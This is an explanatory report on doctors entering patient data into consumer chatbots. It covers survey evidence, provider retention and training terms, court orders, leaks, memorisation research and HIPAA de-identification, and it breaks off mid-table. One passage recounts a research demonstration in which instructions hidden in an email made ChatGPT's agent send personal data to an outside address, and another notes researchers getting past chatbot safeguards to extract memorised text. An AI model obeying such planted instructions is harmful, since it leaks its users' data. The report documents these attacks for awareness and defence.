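A clinician can also know the rule but misjudge what it covers. *Preparing tomorrow’s physicians for AI-driven healthcare* reports that 84% of residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) thought they should not share a patient's name with general AI tools, but only 55% thought this about clinical notes and 33% about imaging data. A resident who believes that only names are confidential could paste in a whole admission note and think they were following the rule. Some doctors in the GMC interviews did not know whether software they used counted as AI, so an AI policy would have been little help to them.

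Other clinicians know that the tools they use are unauthorised. The 15% of clinical staff who admitted using unauthorised AI in Wolters Kluwer's earlier survey mostly knew, at least by the time they answered, because they had to recognise that a tool was unauthorised to report using it. The GPs who reported a ban and had used generative AI may also belong in this group, but Blease and colleagues asked whether they had ever used it, so some may have stopped when the ban came in.

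The Nuffield Trust found that 69% of GPs who had obtained their own AI tools were concerned about patient privacy and data security. The share was the same among GPs whose practice had chosen the tool, and higher, at 82%, among GPs who did not use AI. Some of the GPs who use their own tools despite this concern may never enter patient data, while others may have concluded that the benefit justifies the risk.

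Petersson and colleagues call this last possibility "unethical pro-organizational behavior", meaning that an employee breaks a rule for the good of the organisation or its patients. They argue that professional discretion gives physicians strong grounds to act in what seems to be the patient's best interest, even against the hospital's policy. The theory is reasonable, but the answers they quote don't establish it, because no physician in them mentions a rule, let alone weighs one against a benefit. The physician who de-identified a case before entering it was evidently thinking about confidentiality, and may have believed that removing the identifiers was enough.

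Some GPs weighed the risk and held back. Blease and colleagues analysed free-text comments, averaging about 13 words each, from 611 of the GPs in the 2025 survey. One GP reported using AI very little, and not in direct patient care, because of concerns about the GDPR and regulation. Another wanted to use it for taking notes but found the privacy requirements difficult to meet. Many more had no experience of the tools or asked for training, and 72% of those who commented had never used generative AI in their clinical work. The comments are therefore better evidence of why GPs hesitate than of why some break rules.

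Clinicians who do not know the rule, or think it covers only names, need a short, specific rule with examples. Those who know the rule and break it will learn nothing from another policy email, and will change only if the approved route becomes more attractive or the unapproved one riskier. Training may also encourage use. Only 52 GPs in the 2025 survey had received any from their employer, but they were more likely than the rest to use generative AI, though they may have asked for the training because they already used it. Employers should probably expect training to make use safer, not to reduce it.

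Clinicians may not know the rules on AI partly because they differ from place to place. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups suggested that some integrated care boards, the bodies that plan local NHS services in England, forbade all AI use while others encouraged safe use and pilots. A GP who moves between areas could break a rule by continuing to use AI in the same way.

### Unmet need or breach of duty

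Many researchers and professional bodies see the practice mainly as a sign that employers or health services have failed to meet clinicians' needs. Petersson and colleagues urge healthcare leaders to treat shadow AI as "user-driven innovation", not only as a compliance violation, and to give physicians secure, monitored places to experiment. "Doctors are using these systems because they help," Charlotte Blease says in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), adding that the real risk is the lack of training and oversight. Victoria Tzortziou-Brown, who chairs the RCGP, describes GPs as "flying blind" without national guidance. Clinicians broadly share the complaint. *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of 2,757 clinicians, in which 68% reported insufficient AI training and 60%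 lacked confidence in AI governance.

Those who consider this use a breach of duty focus on the patient. Genevieve Kanter objects that the data have already left the health system, and her objection holds whatever the doctor's reasons were. Some GPs who commented in the 2025 survey were uneasy about third parties having access to patient data. In Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey, 49% of doctors wanted stronger penalties for misusing AI or failing to protect personal data. Only 29% of patients did, although 74% were concerned about privacy and security.

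The need is real, but it explains why clinicians use chatbots better than why they use unapproved ones, and it doesn't reduce the amount of patient information they disclose. Petersson and colleagues argue that shadow AI persists because physicians get the benefits at once, while the risks come later and fall largely on hospitals and the profession. That account leaves out the risk to patients, whose information leaves the hospital. The omission hardly matters for a literature question, where the doctor has at most broken an IT rule, but it matters a good deal for a patient letter or summary, because the chatbot company receives the same text whether the doctor was careless, curious or trying to help.

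## What happens to patient data entered in a consumer account

Suppose the doctor in the invented case pasted the 54-year-old woman's discharge summary into a chatbot on 1 December 2026. The provider may keep the text for three days, for several years, or until the doctor deletes it. The period depends on the provider, the doctor's settings and small actions such as tapping a thumbs-up under the finished letter.

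The providers' own terms and help pages set out most of the rules, and a hospital can do little to check that a company follows them. The rules also change often. ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, counts 24 changes at OpenAI within 30 days. This section describes the rules as of late 2026 unless it gives an earlier date.

### From the phone to the provider's servers

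Copying the summary leaves it on the phone's clipboard, which some phones share with their owner's other devices. If the doctor photographs a hospital screen instead, the picture is usually saved to the phone's photo library and may be copied to a personal cloud account. The chatbot's settings don't affect either copy.

The app encrypts the text on its way to the provider. The mobile network's operator can normally see which service the doctor is using but can't read the summary. The provider's servers decrypt the text because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. Uploaded files go to those servers too. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud under the user's account, not on the computer. Wiping the computer would therefore not delete them.

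The text may also go to third parties. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of outside service providers, "in the US and around the world", and may send parts of it to contractors who label data or work on safety. These contractors have a duty of confidentiality to OpenAI but no agreement with the hospital.

An assistant built into the browser can collect patient data that nobody pasted. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that Gemini in Chrome collects the content and address of the current tab, including some content the user may not see. A doctor who has a web-based patient record open and asks the assistant to explain one blood result could send much of the rest of the page. Google temporarily logs page content to the account but does not show it in the user's activity, so the doctor could not easily check afterwards what was sent.

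### Chat history, files and memory

The summary and the letter appear in the doctor's chat history on every device signed in to the account. Anyone who can open the account can read them, including a partner who shares the family tablet.

OpenAI keeps ordinary chats in a personal account until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat only hides it. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but the user can change that to three months, 36 months or never. Microsoft says the updated Copilot app it released for personal accounts in August 2026 keeps earlier conversations so that users can return to them "at any time".

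If the doctor uploaded the summary as a file, ChatGPT may have saved a separate copy in an area called Library or Space. Deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A file added to a project, including a shared one, stays until someone deletes the file or the project.

Memory features can also retain patient data, because a chatbot may save facts from a chat to tailor later answers. These features are designed for facts about the user, but a doctor's account may be full of facts about other people. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats in this way, so the woman's illness could conceivably affect an answer about a different patient. Deleting the original chat stops Gemini from drawing on it. In Copilot, switching memory off does not delete saved memories, which the user has to remove separately.

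Copilot chats can also influence what the user sees on Microsoft's Bing, Edge and MSN, unless the user turns that sharing off. People without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see advertisements in Copilot, and even non-personalised ads depend on the latest content of the conversation. Microsoft can choose ads this way without giving advertisers the text, but patients are unlikely to expect their discharge summaries to be used to select advertising. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, and Google says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads.

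A temporary ChatGPT chat stays out of the history, creates no memories and is not used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. In both cases, the doctor has to choose the temporary mode before pasting patient data.

### Who can read the text

OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these purposes. The company says it logs every access, but a hospital has no right to inspect those logs.

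Google uses human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, to read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. A user can keep future chats out of this quality review by switching off the "Keep activity" setting, but Google may still use human reviewers to protect its services and users. Google does not publish the share of chats that people read, so nobody outside the company can estimate the chance that a reviewer will read a particular discharge summary.

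If Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. An ordinary discharge summary doesn't break the policy. The software might mistakenly flag one that describes an overdose or a child's injuries, although Anthropic gives no error rate.

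Chatbot providers often reassure users that they separate a chat from the account before reviewing or reusing it. Google, for example, disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback. This protects the doctor much more than the patient, because the patient's age, dates and diagnosis remain in the text. Separation also makes the text harder to withdraw, because the doctor can no longer reach it through the account.

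OpenAI, Google and Microsoft warn users not to enter information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In its October 2025 Copilot terms, Microsoft (2025) also limited the service to personal use, prohibited sharing other people's private information, and had users promise that they held all the rights to whatever they entered. A doctor who pasted a patient's record into Copilot under those terms was arguably breaking Microsoft's rules as well as the hospital's.

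### Whether the provider trains on it

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. The opt-out applies to new conversations, so it may not cover a patient summary that a doctor pasted a week before finding the setting. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, which is a weaker promise than removing it.

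Google trains its models on Gemini chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training, but Google's settings do not stop it from anonymising chats and using that data to improve its services.

Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until 2025. That year, it gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their chats, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report from the time, describes the arrangement as an opt-out. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years. If the user later turns the setting off or deletes the chat, the chat is kept out of future training, but not out of training runs already under way or models already finished. Whether a finished model could reproduce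 the woman's details depends on more than whether her summary was in the training data.

Microsoft, by contrast, has put tighter limits on training in its updated Copilot app. In the older app, Microsoft removes names, addresses and similar identifiers from conversations and uploaded files, then trains on them unless the user opts out or belongs to an excluded group. In the updated app, it does not use prompts, responses or file contents to train foundation models, the large general models that such products run on. Two doctors on the same ward may therefore be under different rules because one has not updated the app.

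Sending feedback can override a user's privacy settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Even with Keep activity off, feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads, and Google may keep what its teams review for up to three years. A doctor who gives the woman's letter a thumbs-up could therefore also send Google other patients' details from the same shift. Microsoft staff review feedback on Copilot, but according to the company's page on the updated app, Microsoft does not train foundation models on it (Microsoft, 2026).

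### Deletion, and the enterprise difference

When the doctor deletes the chat, it disappears from the screen immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they delete it from their systems within 30 days, in this case by the end of December. OpenAI makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for data it must keep for security or legal reasons. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties, disputes and violations of its usage policy. If a Google reviewer has already reviewed the summary, Google may keep it until late 2029, even if the doctor deletes the chat.

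Backups can add to these periods. OpenAI's help page says backups may hold a saved Library file for up to 30 more days after it becomes inactive in a managed workspace. Enterprise customers therefore have to allow for backups too, but they can settle the retention rules in advance.

| Consumer product | Training on chats | Normal retention | After deletion | Human or safety review | Enterprise version |
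|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff and contractors, for listed purposes | No training by default, and the hospital can set retention |
| Gemini | Yes, while Keep activity is on | 18 months, adjustable | Reviewed chats stay up to 3 years | A subset of chats, some even with the setting off | Separate terms for work accounts |
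| Claude | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes; training data up to 5 years | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged | Chats flagged for safety | API text deleted within 30 days, or not kept at all by agreement |
| Copilot, updated app | Not for foundation models | No period stated | No period stated | Possible under the 2025 terms | Administrators can search chats and set retention |
| Copilot, older app | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months | No period stated | Some chats, with no opt-out | No training on work-account chats |

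The enterprise column needs some qualification. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* applies the 30-day rule to text sent through its API, with exceptions for legal duties and policy enforcement, and customers can negotiate a "zero data retention" agreement. An earlier version of Google's page on Workspace ruled out human review and training for work chats in the Gemini app, but allowed up to 18 months of storage. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that an organisation's administrators can search staff members' Copilot chats. This oversight reduces doctors' privacy, but it is part of what makes the approved account more private for patients.

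Terms for enterprise customers can also change. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed this less than three months after launching the models, following complaints from businesses. Until then, a hospital with a zero-retention agreement would have had to avoid those models or accept the change. Organisations that buy a service can push back on such changes, but a doctor with a personal account has no comparable leverage.

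### When a court overrides the settings

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for litigation, and it overrides normal deletion. The main example comes from a copyright case unrelated to medicine. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

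The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. If a doctor pasted in a discharge summary in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI had to keep the chat, which it would normally have erased by the end of July. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its training policies, so a chat excluded from training stayed excluded.

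OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company kept the data it had already set aside. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' side 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The conversations were sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they presumably came mostly from chats that users had never deleted. A protective order limits who may see them and for what purpose.

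These two orders created different risks for patients. The first required OpenAI to keep text that users had asked it to delete. The second gave a limited group of outsiders access to conversations after OpenAI had removed identifiers. Twenty million chats are a small part of what people had typed into ChatGPT over two years, and neither order is evidence that anyone recognised a patient. The orders do show that a judge can extend a provider's ordinary retention period in a dispute that doesn't involve the patient.

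Courts can also gain access to an individual's chats when they are relevant to a case. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in Manhattan in February 2026, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare material about his defence and then passed it to his lawyers. Prosecutors obtained the documents from devices seized at his arrest. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents were not protected by attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence.

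Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The defendant had also acted without instructions from his lawyers, which weakened a separate claim that the documents were protected as trial preparation. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the work.

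The ruling matters most to clinicians when a patient's care has gone wrong. Some GPs use generative AI for complaints, and a doctor facing a negligence claim might well ask a personal chatbot how to explain a missed diagnosis. On Rakoff's reasoning, the other side could argue that neither the question nor the answer is privileged. The doctor's account of the case, including the patient's history, could then become evidence.

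Some of the alarm about the ruling overstates its reach. One trial judge made the decision, other courts need not follow it, and it did not decide what doctors owe their patients. A patient's details remain confidential under medical and privacy law even where a court can order their disclosure. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and held that using it did not give up the protection for trial preparation. The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, because the people involved were in different positions, but they leave doctors with little certainty about how the next court will treat a chat.

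### Documented leaks: shared links and security failures

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google search listed nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. Sharing a chat creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. At the time, users could also tick a box to let search engines find the page, and some evidently did not understand what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages. 404 Media reported that a researcher had by then collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

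The following month Forbes reported a larger case, in which search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button published the conversation at a web address that search engines could find, and users got no clear warning of this. The conversations included medical questions. None of these counts has a separate figure for clinicians, and only chats that users shared were exposed in this way. A doctor might still share one for a good reason, such as to send a colleague a draft letter. Deleting the link later would not remove copies that others had made.

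Security failures have exposed users' private chats. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in open-source software let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. ChatGPT writes these titles from the content of the chat, so a title alone could reveal a diagnosis. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, that anyone with the address could read. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is not clear whether anyone else had accessed it.

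Attackers can also steal data from a provider's suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, which tracked how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. The stolen data included names and email addresses but no chats, so the incident does not prove that ChatGPT conversations leaked, as people sometimes claim. It does show that a supplier the hospital did not choose, and probably did not know about, held data about the provider's users.

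### Possible leaks: connected apps and agents

Many chatbots can now connect to a user's email, calendar and files, and some work as agents that browse websites and send messages for the user. Patient data can therefore leave the account in more ways. If the doctor asks an agent to email the finished letter, the email service receives it and keeps it under its own rules. Google says that deleting Gemini activity does not delete data that other apps have received. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access, but OpenAI says chats that already used the app's data remain.

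Agents can also pass on data by mistake. Google warns that Gemini may share a user's data with third parties "unexpectedly", and Microsoft warns that malicious hidden instructions can deceive an agent. In September 2025 the security company Radware published a working example in which its researchers hid instructions in an email. When ChatGPT's research agent read the inbox, it sent personal data to an address the researchers controlled, without the user having to click on anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published.

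This was a demonstration by researchers in which no patient data was stolen, so it counts as a possible exposure. The risk is greater for a doctor who connects a work mailbox than for one who pastes in a single patient's summary, because the mailbox may contain information about hundreds of patients and the doctor doesn't choose which of it the agent reads.

### What a deletion request can achieve

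Deleting the chat quickly is still worthwhile. Deletion removes the summary from the chat history, where a thief or family member would be most likely to find it, and normally starts the 30-day deletion period at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also keeps the chat out of Claude's future training. A doctor who acts quickly may delete the chat before a reviewer reads it or it is used in training.

To delete patient data as fully as possible, the doctor has to delete the chat, any separately saved file and any memory drawn from it, then withdraw shared links and remove copies in connected apps. Deletion cannot undo a reviewer's reading of the text, remove copies a court has ordered the provider to keep, or erase what a finished model has learned. According to a summary of its training data, OpenAI lets people ask it to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. That could stop the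 chatbot from repeating a detail, but it does not guarantee that the detail will be removed from the data or the model.

The hospital can do less than the doctor. It cannot log in to the personal account or demand that the provider search for the data or certify its deletion. It can ask the doctor for a screenshot of an empty chat history, but that proves only that the chat is no longer visible. It cannot tell whether the provider made a separate copy for review or training, whether the 30 days have run without an exception, or whether the doctor used a second account. Even a cooperative provider may be unable to find a copy it has already separated from the doctor's name. The woman could send the provider a privacy request, but only if she learned that it had received her summary.

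Deleting a chat too soon can also make matters worse. OpenAI cannot restore a deleted chat, so a doctor who deletes it may destroy the only good record of what was disclosed. The hospital then has to rely on the doctor's memory to work out which patients to tell. It is better to stop using the chat, tell the hospital's privacy officer, and make a secure record of exactly what was entered before deleting the chat.

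## Whether a trained model can reveal the data it was given

*Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare, warns that a model can reveal sensitive information to third parties if someone has previously entered it. This common fear can come true only if the provider trains a model on the chat and the model stores enough of the text to reproduce it. For a single pasted discharge summary, the risk is probably very small, and smaller than the risk that someone reads the stored chat.

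### From a prompt to a model

A chatbot's model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a conversation as it happens. It can refer to earlier text in the same chat because the app resends that text with each new message. Memory features work similarly, by adding text saved in the user's account to later prompts, and neither process passes anything to another user.

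The summary can affect the model's weights only if the provider later trains on it. If the account's settings allow training, the provider selects some of the eligible chats, filters out unsuitable ones, and may remove duplicates and identifiers such as names. The summary could drop out at any of these stages, or reach training with its clinical details intact.

During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This happens trillions of times. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), the average clinical note is about 2,645 tokens long. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) puts the main training data of OLMo 3, an open model, at about 6 trillion tokens.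 One average note would be about one part in 2.3 billion of that data. Its share would be much larger if the provider used chats in the later stage of training that shapes how the chatbot answers, because that stage uses far less text.

### What memorisation and extraction mean

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a training text as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights hold information about it. Memorised text counts as extracted only when someone prompts the model and gets the text back, so a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

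The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models*. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

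Here p is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens that follow. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability, it will reproduce the passage about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time.

A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Many clinical notes contain the words "no known drug allergies", for example. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with similar text that the model was not trained on. When they gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the start of a Wikipedia passage, it produced the exact next 10 tokens for 7.5% of training passages. The rate for passages outside the training data was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent successes were false positives. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, so chance could explain a much smaller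 share of the matches.

The same comparison shows that text can count as memorised even when it is very unlikely to be extracted. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, some book passages counted as memorised although the probability of extracting them in a single attempt was as low as 10⁻²¹ or 10⁻²⁷. At 10⁻²¹, a billion attempts per second would take about 30,000 years, on average, to produce one success.

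*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives another definition, counterfactual memorisation, which measures the difference that one text makes:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

This definition is the most relevant to the woman in the invented case because it concerns whether her summary changed the model at all. But measuring that change directly means training many models, some with her summary and some without, which nobody is likely to do for one patient.

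### Why some text is more at risk

Repetition raises the risk because each copy in the training data pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Larger models can also store more. In earlier research, extraction consistently increased with both repetition and model size, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Models memorise some training sequences and not others, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some earlier estimates put the memorised share between 0.1% and 10%.

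Unusual text is also vulnerable. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, says that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. This is compatible with the finding about repetition. A model can predict a common sentence from general patterns of language, but it is unlikely to get a strange surname or reference number right unless its weights hold that string, which is more likely if the training data contained several copies.

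A model is unlikely to reveal a single pasted note, because the note appears only once in the training data and shares much of its wording with thousands of others. A rare name next to a rare disease may be easier to recover, because little other text in the training data connects that name with anything else. Typing the name would also give the model a very specific cue. The risk would rise further if the doctor pasted successive versions of the same record, since clinicians often copy text from one note into the next.

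There is little direct evidence that rarity alone exposes a patient. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records. They gave it a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that appeared only once in the training data, then checked whether it predicted a sensitive condition. Two results worried them, but in both the rare code pointed strongly to the condition, so general medical knowledge could explain the prediction.

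### Extraction from general models

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training passages, including personal identifiers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That year, Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT, an older type of language model, on hospital notes and tried to recover patient information from it, but their simple methods recovered nothing meaningful (*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*). In 2023, other researchers got an earlier version of ChatGPT to output training text despite its safeguards.

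Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using the openings of well-known books. In single runs with different settings for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. Most experiments on the 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the book.

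Newer models have replaced these four, but the experiment showed that a commercial chatbot's safeguards do not reliably stop it from revealing memorised text. It is much weaker evidence about patient data, because a famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in full or in quotations, and the researchers already knew how the book began.

Barmina and colleagues measured how often models reproduce training text without a deliberate attack. They tested three open models and searched the complete training data for matches. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. When they used the true openings of training documents, 9.0% to 13.6% did. A doctor's ordinary question is much more like the everyday sentences than the document openings.

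But the models sometimes produced more training text when they had no prompt. Most of it was duplicated licences, computer code and templates. Even so, 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that appeared only once in its training data, so text that appears only once can still be exposed. None of the three models had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower these rates.

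### Models trained on health records

Researchers find much more leakage when they train a model directly on medical records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. When they then gave it the first 50 tokens of each record, 2.3% of outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. With the first 500 tokens, the share was 28%, compared with 7% for the model before this training.

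The trained model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This total overstates the exposure, because the names include clinicians' names and a model can guess an age. But Li and colleagues also reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 98 sensitive details outside the standard identifiers, such as a history of alcohol misuse.

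Ronaghi and colleagues asked how much a person would need to know about a patient before a model revealed more. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, three times over on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients. To separate recall from guessing, they compared patients from the training data with similar patients whose notes they had left out, for each of six sensitive diagnoses.

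The table gives the average results as AUROC, a score for how well the model's outputs distinguished patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the tester knew | AUROC for patients in the training data | Gain over patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
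| The same, with name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Appointment details, which a relative or billing clerk could easily know, made a large difference. With these details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 96% of outputs contained a passage from the patient's own notes. However, 36% of the matching text was template wording, such as lists of normal findings. The scores also count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of outputs for abortion and HIV.

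This is strong evidence that a model can reveal patient data, but the conditions were very different from those of a prompt pasted into a chatbot. The average patient had 14 notes and the model trained on each note three times, so it trained on text about that patient 42 times. All the notes were clinical and identifiable, and the model had no chatbot training afterwards.

An experiment at a Munich hospital more closely resembles clinicians' use of chatbots. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 German discharge summaries to train small models to write follow-up plans. Names appeared only in the input text, never in the plans the models learned to write. Similarly, a doctor who pastes in a summary containing a patient's name is asking for a letter rather than a list of names.

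The researchers gave the models the 50 tokens that came before a name. The smallest Llama model completed one name correctly before training and one after, while an 8-billion-parameter version completed 13 before and 8 after. When the researchers also gave the first letter of the name, the smallest model's total rose from 25 before training to 91 after, but these included only 15 different names, the same number as before training. How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it.

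These results are fairly reassuring about names but less so about diagnoses. If a provider trains on the chatbot's answers, the letter the chatbot wrote for the woman is part of what the next model learns to produce, and that letter repeats her clinical history. The largest model in the Munich study had only 12 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may memorise more.

### Confirming a record or inventing a patient

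A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester already has the text and measures whether the model predicts it unusually well. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than chance, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on the scale used in the table. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference between hospital records inside and outside their model's training data.

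A positive result can be damaging if the training data came from an HIV clinic, for example, because it reveals that the person was a patient there. With a general chatbot, it would mainly show that someone had given the provider the woman's summary. That would be more useful to a hospital investigating a disclosure than to a stranger, who would already need the summary to run the test. The commercial systems that Ahmed and colleagues tested did not supply the token probabilities that such tests normally use.

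A model can also invent a plausible patient. A chatbot asked for an example of a rare disease may well describe a 54-year-old woman with a name, symptoms and a date of admission. Some inventions will match real people. In the Munich study, before the smallest Llama model had trained on any of the summaries, it produced, 1,940 times, names that appeared somewhere in them. To show that a model has revealed a patient's data, someone has to find the original record, establish that it was in the training data, and rule out a chance match. An invented patient can still harm a real person if readers believe the description is about that person.

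### Whether this has happened, and how it compares with stored chats

None of the studies described here documents a clinician's prompt reappearing in an answer to another user. The earlier work on clinical models that Ronaghi and colleagues review also consists of experiments. The lack of documented cases is only modest evidence that this has never happened, because such a leak would be hard to recognise. The user who received the text would probably assume the patient was invented, and the hospital would never see the answer.

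Stored chats are a more immediate risk than the trained model. Anyone who gains access to one can read the complete summary without having to prompt a model or wonder whether it invented the patient. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy is about more than memorisation, cites the shared Grok and ChatGPT conversations that appeared in search engines.

However, data a model has memorised is harder to remove than data a company has stored. Szep and colleagues tried four ways of reducing memorisation during or after training, and the most effective one reduced the direct recovery of names by only about 40%.

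## Whether removing the name protects the patient

Deleting the patient's name before pasting a note is worthwhile because a reviewer, thief or family member who opens the chat can no longer simply read who it is about. But many clinicians treat a prompt without a name as anonymous. Some of the surveyed residents seem to have done so when they ruled out sharing names, but not clinical notes, with general AI tools. Whether a prompt without a name can still identify the patient depends on what else it contains and who reads it.

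### The two American routes to de-identification

Under HIPAA, health information stops being PHI once a hospital has de-identified it by one of the two methods in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR).

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, record numbers, places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

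Expert Determination requires a qualified person to make a statistical judgement that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the patient is "very small", and to document the analysis. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) sets no number for "very small". Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, know of no case in which anyone has applied this method to live chatbot use. A doctor will not consult a statistician before writing a prompt, so in practice the prompt has to pass Safe Harbor.

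The table applies Safe Harbor to details that a prompt about the woman in the invented case might contain.

| Detail in the prompt | Safe Harbor | Reason |
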